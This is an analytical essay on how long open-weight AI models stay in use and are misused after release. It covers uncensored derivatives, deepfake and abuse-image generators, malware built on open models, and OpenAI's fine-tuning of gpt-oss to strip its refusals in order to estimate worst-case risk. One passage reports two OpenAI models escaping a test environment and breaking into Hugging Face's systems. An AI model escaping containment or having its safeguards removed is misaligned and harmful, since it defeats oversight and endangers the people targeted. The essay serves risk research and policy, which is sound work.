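A download shows only that somebody fetched the files. They may never have run the model, or they may have copied it to a thousand servers and served millions of people. Lambert and Brand obtained figures on actual use, measured in tokens, from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models.

By contrast, Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, even though Llama downloads from Hugging Face continued in the tens of millions. Customers may still have been using Llama on OpenRouter, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, and no single version of Llama was among them.

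New models also rise quickly on OpenRouter. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 percent of the tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had up to 75.6 percent in June 2025, when R1 was five months old, but DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 percent by January 2026. OpenRouter customers seem to change models over a few months, which is close to the pace at which new open models take the lead.

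The difference makes sense because switching takes more work for people who run a model on their own machine. They have to download the new model, check whether it fits in memory, test everything again, and repeat any fine-tuning they did on the old one. Someone who rents a model through a service like this can often switch by changing a name in a settings file.

A hosting service can also make its customers move by ceasing to offer an old model.

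OpenRouter's customers are not typical users of open models. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because it has a limited set of users and models, and because it attracts traffic for models that are hard to rent elsewhere. Its customers can also switch models most easily. People who host models themselves find switching hardest, but there is no equivalent figure for them because their use leaves no central record. They matter more for misuse, since no hosting company is watching what they do.

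A developer might therefore use a different time horizon for each group. Several months covers most of the time that people who rent a model use it. For people who run their own copy, the scientific papers are a better guide, and they suggest two or three years for models released in 2023.

### From ordinary use to risk

An old open model keeps improving after release as long as students, hobbyists and companies build on it. Some of them will publish better training data, better tools and easier ways to run the model, all of which anyone can use. In the safety margin, this means g(h) keeps rising with h. If the developer of a popular 2023 model had planned for five months of improvements, it would have left out most of the research people did with that model.

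By its third year, even an improved Llama 2 was far behind newer open models for most purposes, so the later research may not have made anyone less safe.

Ordinary users also have reasons for staying with an old model that many misusers don't share. A researcher wants results that are comparable with last year's. A hospital that has spent months checking Llama 3.1 on patient letters would have to check any replacement just as carefully. A scammer can try a new model in an afternoon and keep it if it works. But scammers may share hobbyists' reasons for staying, such as having only one graphics card or already having a version of the old model with its refusals removed. The length of time scientists keep using old models probably overstates how long the average misuser would, though it is unclear by how much.

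A fall in use doesn't make an old model safe. Trišović treats a model's lifespan as over when its use has fallen to half its peak, but the files remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy. A single capable user is enough to cause a rare and catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic, so it hardly matters how many other people still use the model. The number of users matters more for fraud and fake sexual images, where a model that millions of people still run in its third year can do more damage than a better one that few people can run.

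## Do harmful users build on old open models or new ones?

Harmful users build on both old and new open models, and their choice seems to depend mostly on whether an older model can already do what they want. In March 2026, people who make child sexual abuse images were still using an image generator from October 2022. Three months later, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing a text model that was nine days old.

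### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The longest-running documented case is the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway released in October 2022. Within weeks, Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, released version 2.0 after excluding pornography from the training data. The Internet Watch Foundation (2023), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, quotes an offender who complained that the filtering made version 2.0 much harder to misuse, so the new version did not replace the old one for people who wanted to make such images.

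Two years later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child-safety organisation Thorn. Thorn considers the model unusually dangerous because its training data contained sexually explicit images and, as Stanford researchers discovered in 2023, some images of child abuse.

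Much of the harm came from further training after release. According to Thorn, offenders mostly used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that somebody had trained further. About 66 percent of the AI-made abuse images that Thorn sampled in 2023 looked like photographs, compared with 82.8 percent in a later sample. Runway's weights had not changed in the meantime, so any part of that increase that came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a post-release gain. Thorn doesn't break the figures down by model, and newer generators may account for some of the increase.

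Attempts to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 came late and achieved little. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researcher David Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway took its copy off Hugging Face eight months later and described the removal as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. But other people had uploaded copies, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around January 2025. Most of those downloads had nothing to do with abuse, but they show that the model was still easy to get.

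If Runway had looked ahead only to the next version, it would have considered just the first few weeks. Nearly all the misuse Thorn describes happened later.

### The move to newer image and video models

Some people switched when a better image generator appeared. Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI engineers, released Flux in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues then searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. They found 1,271 variants of Flux and 810 of all Stable Diffusion models combined. About 96 percent of these variants depicted women.

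In less than five months, deepfake variants of Flux had reached 721,705 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,049 for variants of Stable Diffusion. The Flux variants averaged about 144,000 downloads a month over 5 months, while the Stable Diffusion variants averaged about 30,000 a month over the 25 months after Civitai launched in November 2022.

This comparison probably exaggerates the move to Flux, because Hawkins and colleagues searched for variants with the model family's name in their titles. When they counted everything on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", they found 34,439 variants, about 18 times the 1,884 deepfake variants from that site in the first comparison. Flux came out in August 2024. If no month had more uploads than December 2024, which had almost 2,400, then at least 22,000 of the 34,439 were uploaded before Flux came out. Most of the collection therefore depended on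 older models, even if newer uploads were moving away from them.

A 2026 working paper published by the Council of the European Union suggests that people on the dark web were using both old and new models. It lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022, the more advanced Stable Diffusion XL from 2023, and Flux among the models in use. Many people reportedly still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it is easy to start with and needs less computing power.

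The wait for a substitute therefore depended on the user's computer. Stable Diffusion XL arrived after 9 months and Flux after 22, so people with good hardware may have had a replacement within two years. People with weak hardware may still have been waiting in March 2026, after 41 months. Some of them may have stayed with the old model out of habit, in which case 41 months is an overestimate.

Video changed much faster. Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 13 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026). The early videos flickered and people in them moved jerkily, but by 2025 realistic ones were common. The charity says open models remain offenders' "tool of choice", partly because nobody monitors what people do with them on their own machines.

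The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. It also warns that its count of AI videos depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, so the true increase may be much smaller than 265-fold. But most offenders previously could not make realistic video, and they seem to have started as soon as newer models made it possible. Further improvements to a 2022 image generator probably contributed little to this.

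Offenders do not seem especially attached to old models. An analyst who monitors their forums says in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* that offenders praise "every new development in generative AI" for what it lets them make. They may still keep an old model for still images while using a new one for video.

### Fraud, malware and military research

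Only a few cases involving text models are well known. In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released in June 2021. Meta's LLaMA, a much stronger model, had been out for almost five months when SlashNext published its report.

Later sellers reused the WormGPT name but not its original model, GPT-J. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported on two such services. One, advertised from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open model that the French company Mistral AI had released ten months earlier. The other ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The sellers evidently saw no advantage in improving GPT-J, but they were different sellers, so this doesn't show one gang changing models.

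In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported LameHug, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. LameHug relied on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model that Alibaba had released eight months earlier. The attackers used an unmodified copy hosted by Hugging Face, so the case is better evidence of how long a model stays in use than of how much it improves after release.

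The chatbot ChatBIT is a less clear case of misuse. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at institutes belonging to the Chinese military, had built it for military intelligence work. Their June 2024 paper described a modified version of LLaMA with 13 billion weights. Meta had released the original 16 months earlier, and its terms prohibited military use. Meta told Reuters that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on its own AI.

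All four open models were at least eight months old at the time, while none of the completed leads in Epoch AI's data lasted five months. A developer that looked ahead only until the next open model took the lead would have missed all of these cases. But better open models were already available each time. Meta's reply is an informal version of the supersession argument. It is fairly convincing for ChatBIT, since a military institute could easily have obtained a newer model, and Chinese companies were by then publishing strong ones of their own.

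### Which models people strip of their safeguards

Uncensored models provide a larger sample. These are derivatives whose makers have deliberately removed the training to refuse harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, built on 67 types of model. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Llama was a popular base, and the study suggests Llama 2's strong performance and fairly permissive licence contributed to its popularity.

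10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged versions that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 57 percent were built on Western models and 38 percent on Chinese ones. Among those whose base 10a Labs could identify, Llama was the base for 52 percent of the Western group and Qwen for 80 percent of the Chinese group. Each family therefore accounted for roughly 30 percent of the total (0.57 × 0.52 and 0.38 × 0.80).

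That even split followed a quick change. Chinese models were the base for 1 percent of new uncensored releases in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs thinks it rose because Qwen had become widely used, not because the people who remove safeguards particularly preferred Chinese models. If so, a model that is popular with ordinary users will probably attract people who remove safeguards too.

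Neither study shows how old the base models were. A new Llama derivative might be based on Llama 2 from 2023 or Llama 4 from 2025, and other Western bases may also be new, because Google and Mistral AI have continued to release models. The counts show that people adopted a new family within about a year, but not how quickly they abandoned old versions within each family.

Most people who download an uncensored model probably aren't criminals. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classified 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious. The rest could have both harmless and harmful uses. One person had published two hacking tools built on an uncensored version of Mixtral from the Dolphin family of models. Mistral AI released Mixtral in December 2023, so its weights were up to 27 months old when 10a Labs finished collecting data. By then,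 stronger open models had been available for nearly two years.

10a Labs used an AI model to sort all these entries, and no human checked a sample for accuracy. 10a Labs also left out private collections and Chinese hosting sites. The broad shift towards Qwen is too large to be a classification error, but the 25 percent figure is much less certain.

### Why an old base can be cheaper

A better model doesn't help someone if moving to it costs more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a scammer could earn an extra b dollars a month with a newer model, and has to spend F dollars, including the value of the time, to adapt and test it. The move pays for itself after

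F ÷ b months.

If the new model writes slightly better emails and brings in $50 a month more, a $600 move takes a year to pay off. Another model will probably have come out by then, so the scammer may reasonably keep the old one. A $50 move would pay off in one month. If the old model can't do the job at all, b is the whole income from the new activity, so even an expensive move may be worthwhile.

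This would explain why users stay with old models for harms those models can already produce and switch to newer ones for harms they can't. In 2024, a newer generator helped a little with still images, but realistic video wasn't possible without one.

Several things raise F. An old model may have many add-ons that work only with that base, so someone who moves from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux has to find or make new ones. The user also loses the benefit of what other people have learned about the old model, such as which settings work and where it fails.

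Hardware can be the largest cost for someone whose computer runs only a small model. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the range most suitable for laptops and ordinary graphics cards, made up 41 percent of all entries in the data from 10a Labs.

Many users also apparently choose whatever model is easiest to install, even if a better one exists. Thirty percent of the programs that 10a Labs found used Dolphin models, mainly because they were available by default in Ollama, which installs a model with a single command. The number of new programs using uncensored models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth began before the supply of uncensored models rose sharply, and it coincided with improvements to Ollama.

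### Switching is getting cheaper

One reply is that F is falling. In late 2025, someone published a program that automates much of the work of removing safeguards. People had been releasing about 89 original uncensored models a month, and over the next four and a half months they released about 338 a month. Those months account for around 44 percent of all the originals in the 26 months that 10a Labs studied. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and one of them removed safeguards from models in 72 base-model families in 79 days.

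Only a few people have to do this work before everyone else can switch. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged versions, and some of these services take requests from users. On Civitai, one person uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants. When such people adopt a new base model, the thousands who rely on them can follow with little effort, but many will stay with an old one if the uploaders do.

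Image models are also easy to adapt. Hawkins and colleagues found that makers of deepfake variants typically needed only a little data, a little time and a good home computer. In December 2024, four months after Flux was released, 44.3 percent of that month's Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. By then, the community had rebuilt much of its collection on Flux, sooner than most developers would have completed a yearly safety review.

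This weakens but doesn't defeat the argument that old models stay important because others have already done the work on them. Most of the text models in these counts have only had their refusals removed, which exposes abilities they already had. Being able to remove refusals quickly from a new model doesn't mean someone can quickly teach it a new skill. Easier methods also help people improve old models, so they don't always favour new ones.

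We therefore can't infer much about risk from continued use alone. A count of derivatives doesn't distinguish a fraudster who could easily switch to a newer model but hasn't from one whose machine can't run anything newer.

### Newer models and harder attacks

The best evidence that a new open model can make a difference immediately comes from hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 in more detail. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

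That price excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic environment to run them in. They spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. They attacked only their own test machines, and they reported an unpublished flaw used in the attacks to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it in the next version. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not that criminals are carrying it out.

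GLM-5.3 was new. Z.AI announced it on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights had been public for about three weeks when the first of the six Firefox versions came out, and for about two months when the last did.

An older open model would probably have failed, though this isn't certain. Ament and colleagues write that such attacks used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at writing exploits, which suggests that a year-old model would need a very large post-release gain to match a new one, which anybody could download instead.

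The line between old and new is less clear for GLM-5.3, because it shares its base with GLM-5.2, whose weights went up on Hugging Face on June 16, according to SemiAnalysis. In principle, a capable enough outside team could have started from those weights and reached a similar result in August, but nobody is known to have done so.

Criminals were interested in GLM-5.2 too. On June 25, nine days after the weights appeared, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a consultant at the security company GuidePoint who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing its use. Some of these hackers may never use the model in an attack, but the discussions show that they weren't waiting for a familiar model to improve.

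Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, reached a more alarming conclusion about the next version. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, while also being useful to defenders. Their assessment is based on tests, whereas Lambert based his more relaxed view in the early autumn on the lack of visible real-world effects.

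### How old were the models?

This section includes only cases where the base model is known. A base model's age is the time between its release and the date of the reported use. The abuse videos are excluded because the Internet Watch Foundation doesn't publish the names of the models used to make them.

| Base model | Released | Reported use | Date of use or report | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
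| GPT-J | June 2021 | WormGPT, for fraudulent emails | July 2023 | 25 months |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Abuse images, as the most popular base | November 2024 | 25 months |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Abuse images, alongside newer models | March 2026 | 41 months |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | ChatBIT, for military intelligence | June 2024 | 16 months |
| Mixtral | December 2023 | A later WormGPT | October 2024 | 10 months |
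| Mixtral, through Dolphin | December 2023 | Two hacking tools on GitHub | By March 2026 | Up to 27 months |
| Flux | August 2024 | Deepfakes of real people | December 2024 | 4 months |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | LameHug malware | July 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hackers' forum discussions | June 2026 | 9 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI's Firefox test, with no victims | September to October 2026 | Up to 2 months |

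Old models are clearly common in harms that don't require the best model available, such as fraudulent emails and fake images. Most of the base models in those rows were many months old. But old models don't dominate the whole group. People produced large numbers of deepfakes with Flux almost immediately after its release, and by 2026 offenders were using several generations of image model.

The evidence that new models dominate harms limited by model capability is weaker. The two GLM rows and the rise in abuse videos are consistent with this, but one GLM row describes forum talk and the other an experiment by researchers. The table has no documented case of criminals using a new open model to cause a harm that no older open model could have helped with. For biological weapons, where the question matters most, there are no misuse cases to count.

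The table can include only misuse that somebody discovered and published, which distorts the ages, partly because discovery takes time. Thorn and Stanford first reported the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in June 2023, when the model was eight months old, so offenders must have started using it while it was still fairly new. The later rows show that they kept using it, so 41 months should not be read as the age at which people adopt a model.

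Recent models have the opposite problem, because they are too new to appear in the table as old bases. GLM-5.3 can't yet be listed as a three-year-old base, even if people keep misusing it until 2029. Researchers also tend to test the newest and strongest models, which makes new models more prominent in the evidence on hacking. The case for new models would be much stronger if Epoch AI had given an improved 2024 model the same budget and it had failed.

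Some kinds of user are easier to find than others. 10a Labs could see only what people posted publicly, and the Internet Watch Foundation says that much of the abuse material is in encrypted or offline places it cannot see. Image files sometimes identify the model that made them, but often they don't. A skilled group running a large new model on its own servers might leave very little for outsiders to study, and so might a person running an old model on a home computer. It is hard to tell which of the two the published cases miss more often.

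The most relevant case for a long horizon would be an old open model that outsiders had improved until it could do something harmful that no newer open model could do for the same people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes close because outsiders trained it further, its first successor was filtered, and some of its users could not run later models. For the text models in the table, a newer open model would probably have worked just as well.

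## What happens if every developer counts on the next release?

A developer can count on its model being superseded only if other companies keep releasing better open models. Those companies can count on the next release too, and a series of releases that each look harmless can end in a dangerous one.

### Ten small additions

Suppose the best open model scores 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and serious harm becomes feasible at 115. Ten developers then release one model each, two months apart, and each model scores 2 points more than the last. Every developer compares its model with the best one already available and decides that a 2-point gain is too small to matter. The seventh model scores 114 and the eighth scores 116, so open models cross the threshold in month 16, even though the eighth developer made the same judgement as the other nine on the same kind of evidence.

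Also checking each model against the threshold of 115 would have stopped the eighth release, but it might have allowed the seventh. If outsiders add 0.4 points a month to any released model, the seventh will reach 114.8 by the time the eighth is due, so it passes a check that looks two months ahead. But if the eighth developer then holds its model back, nothing supersedes the seventh, and outsiders bring it to 115 two weeks after the eighth was due.

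Withholding the eighth model therefore delays the danger by only half a month. Withholding any other single model doesn't delay it at all, because the eighth still comes out on time, so the ten separate effects add up to half a month. But if all ten developers had held back, outsiders would have had only the original model to work on and would have needed 37.5 months to bring it from 100 to 115. Together, the ten releases bring the danger forward by 21.5 months, and developers who each measure their own marginal effect correctly can still miss nearly all of that combined effect.

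### A baseline that rises

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that small additions to risk could eventually lead someone to release an unacceptably dangerous model, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario. It supports measuring marginal risk, but advises companies or regulators to set "a stable tolerable risk threshold" first to prevent this. The open-weight chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that acceptable-looking releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, but not the advice to set a threshold first. Neither passage quantifies the risk that has built up this way so far.

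Transformer called the baseline for gpt-oss a "moving target", and OpenAI helped to move it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss. A company can therefore raise the baseline for its open model by releasing a better closed one. But a better closed model is a weak reason for calling the open one safe, because OpenAI can block a criminal from using GPT-5 but not from using gpt-oss.

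The least cautious company can also set the baseline against which others judge their own releases. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. The first company can then compare its model with its competitor's and find that releasing its own would add almost no risk.

Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are well below the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the closed frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an open model that is 10 points behind today would have been about 4 points ahead a year ago. A developer following only this advice could give light checks to a model that would have needed the most intensive ones a year earlier. Tse and colleagues guard against this by also keeping fixed red lines and asking developers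 to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different release threshold.

### How one release brings on the next

The ten developers in the example worked independently, but real developers learn from one another and often start from one another's weights. The AI Wire reports that, according to Hugging Face, most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models.

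The supersession argument has a problem when the newer model is built from the older one. Suppose an American company takes model O, which scores 100, trains it further and releases the result as S, which scores 112. S supersedes O, but it is also O with 12 points of later improvement. O's developer can't exclude those 12 points from its margin by ending its horizon on the day S comes out, because the margin was meant to cover such improvement.

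Few of the leading open models clearly fit this description, though Stable Beluga 2, which was built on Llama 2, does. DeepSeek built R1 and Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on their own earlier models, whose weights they would have had even without publishing them. In Epoch AI's data, every leading open model from DeepSeek-V3 to late May 2026 was Chinese, so the large American derivatives of that period did not take the lead from the models they were built on.

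A model can also help train a successor that shares none of its weights. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company did the pretraining itself, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, so a count of Kimi derivatives would miss Inkling. Thinking Machines could presumably have used another open model instead, so Moonshot's release helped only to the extent that K2.5 was a better source of data than the next best model.

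Published research on one open model can also improve later ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China used it for their experiments, and later models benefited from the results. Qwen now has that role, and Chinese companies routinely build on one another's innovations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes a similar cycle in which wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Some of this would continue if a company kept its weights private, because a paper can spread a training method without them. Lambert also thinks that much of open developers' progress comes from training on the outputs of closed models, though he expects this to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes more important.

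Competition can affect whether a company publishes its weights. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* says that Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, moved towards open release in the months after R1. Moonshot has since produced several of the leading open models. If R1's success persuaded Moonshot to publish them, DeepSeek helped bring about the models that overtook its own. The timing is consistent with this, but Moonshot may have had other reasons. Competition can also discourage developers from building successors. Lambert expects the crowded market to push many small and medium-sized developers into niches or other kinds of business, because users adopt only the most successful open models.

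In the earlier example with a threshold of 108, S arrives in month 5 with a score of 112, before O's gains can matter. Suppose that S would have arrived only in month 9 if O's developer had kept its weights private. Releasing O then brings the danger forward by four months, even though S reaches 108 first. A longer horizon wouldn't capture this when S contains none of O's weights, because O's margin covers only improvements to O. The developer would have to count the four months separately, as part of the marginal risk of releasing O. The developer therefore can't treat S's arrival as an outside event that makes its own decision safer.

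### If the releases stop

A developer's model may turn out to be the last major open release, or the last for several years. Nothing would then supersede it, and every later improvement to it would raise the open frontier. The new American chip rule could slow releases, and companies may also choose to stop. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models private. The same essay defends open release but acknowledges that few companies can afford to give away such expensive models, and that those companies would do so "perhaps only for a time".

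The table shows what happens if the ten releases stop early. Outsiders keep adding 0.4 points a month to the last model released.

| Last model released | Release month | Score at release | Month in which it reaches 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 8 | 108 | 25.5 |
| Fifth | 10 | 110 | 22.5 |
| Sixth | 12 | 112 | 19.5 |
| Seventh | 14 | 114 | 16.5 |

If all ten developers use a one-year horizon, they each allow for 4.8 points of later gains. The fifth model passes, at 114.8, and the sixth fails, at 116.8. If all the later developers hold back too, the fifth model is the last. Outsiders bring it to 115 after twelve and a half months, two weeks after its horizon ends. The stricter rule still delays the danger from month 16 to month 22.5, but it also prevents the release of the successors that would have made a one-year horizon long enough. The fifth model would stay below 115 for good only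 if its total gain had a limit. That could happen if outsiders find the easy improvements first and then run out of ideas, but a developer would need evidence of this before release.

Choosing a horizon therefore requires a forecast of what other companies will do. If a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that open releases will stop after its own, it can be at most 90 percent sure that a successor will arrive in time, however long a horizon it chooses. Even a small chance of a long wait can make up most of the expected wait. A 10 percent chance of a three-year wait adds 3.6 months, while the median lead in Epoch AI's data lasted less than two months.

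How long past open models kept their lead is also a poor guide to the future, because most of those models were too weak to cause the worst harms. Companies have more reason to stop publishing models, and governments to ban publication, as models approach a dangerous level. The last open release is therefore likely to be close to that level already, and its developer would have the greatest need to consider how much the model could improve over the long run.

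Lambert thinks open model releases are unlikely to stop. In February 2026 he wrote that by far the most likely future was a continuation of the current pattern, with the best open models six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He also expected wealthy countries to use open models to build their own AI industries, which could bring in new developers if some of the current ones leave. He made that forecast nine months before the chip rule took effect.

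### What one company's restraint can achieve

Supporters of open release can reply that one company's restraint changes little when several others keep publishing. The half-month delay in the example supports this for a mid-ranked company, but not for one that is far ahead. If the first of the ten models had scored 116 in month 2 and the others had kept to their schedule, withholding it would have delayed the danger by fourteen months.

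Companies that can achieve little alone may achieve more by agreeing on a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. In the example, a shared one-year horizon delays the eighth model by six and a half months. An agreement would be fragile, though, because one company could undo the whole delay by releasing the eighth model on schedule.

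Restraint also has drawbacks, including for defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code, the safety guardrails of the leading closed models blocked the work, so they used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* uses the incident to argue that guardrails on closed models can create security problems. AI Frontiers argues more broadly that without strong open models, businesses and public agencies would have to depend on a few large companies whose systems they can't inspect. The Singapore Consensus warns that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power.

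Someone who dismisses a model's risks because another open model will do the same job should discount its benefits for the same reason. Hugging Face needed a capable open model, but it might have managed with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been available since April, if Z.AI had kept GLM-5.2 private.

A third reply combines a fixed limit with marginal comparison. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line, and uses marginal comparison to decide how much testing and protection other models need. The red line would stop the release of the eighth model in the example, even though that model adds only 2 points.

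The limit is harder to justify once a competitor has exceeded it. If a model that scores 116 is already public, withholding a second one protects hardly anyone and deprives the public of its benefits. Keeping to the limit might still help preserve an agreement or deny attackers a version that is cheaper to run, but those reasons are narrower than the original one.

Tse and colleagues do allow the capability threshold to rise as society becomes better able to withstand attacks. If better screening of DNA orders meant that an attacker needed a model scoring 125 instead of 115 to cause the harm, raising the limit to 125 would be reasonable because the tolerated risk would stay the same. A developer that raised the limit because a competitor had published a model scoring 116, however, would be accepting more risk.

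### What a delay gives defenders

A preparation window is the time between when defenders learn that AI can do something dangerous and when attackers can use that ability freely. When the ability appears first in closed models, the window is roughly the lag between closed and open models, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking.

If defenders need D months to prepare and the window lasts W months, people are exposed for

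D − W months,

or not at all if W is longer than D. Suppose a defence takes six months to build and the window is four. People are exposed for two months, so delaying the open model by two months removes the exposure, and a third month adds nothing. If the defence takes three years, people are exposed for 32 months, and each month of delay removes only one of them. A short delay can therefore solve a problem that defenders are about to fix anyway, while slower defences need either a much longer delay or a faster start.

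This assumes that defenders begin work at once and don't relax when they have more time. A delay may achieve little where nobody uses the extra time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage.

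Defenders also prepare better if they can use the model before attackers can. Z.AI gave security partners that chance by staging the release of GLM-5.3, publishing the weights two weeks after the announcement. Two weeks may be enough to fix some newly discovered flaws, but hospitals and small firms often take much longer to install the fixes. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also proposes staged releases, along with direct support for defenders.

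Frequent releases make it harder for defenders to keep up. If a new leading model appears every two months and defenders need six months to adapt to each one, three more will have come out by the time they are ready for the first. Tse and colleagues therefore say that open release makes society safer only if defences improve faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

Later improvements to an existing model can also shorten the extra time that other companies meant to give defenders. Suppose the developers of the eighth, ninth and tenth models all agree to wait six months, so that the eighth comes out in month 22 instead of month 16. Outsiders are still improving the seventh, which reaches 115 in month 16.5, so defenders get two extra weeks instead of six months. To protect the full delay, the seventh model's developer would have needed to use an eight-month horizon, and the model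 would have failed at 117.2. But the developer published the weights in month 14, perhaps before anyone had proposed the delay.

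## How far ahead have developers and regulators looked, and how far should a margin reach?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to see what an attacker might achieve. They did not estimate how many months or years of later improvement the result would cover. The testing rules that Meta and Z.AI have published since then don't specify a length of time either.

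### Making gpt-oss more dangerous on purpose

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call OpenAI's method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could collect specialist data but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as this attacker, using the company's private reinforcement-learning methods.

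They began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and its general ability stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Early tests showed it was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. They therefore had o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

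They compared the results with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", a danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
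| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, 1 point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3, clearly above all three open models |
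| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not tested | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Not tested | No successes without help, the same as o3 |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access.

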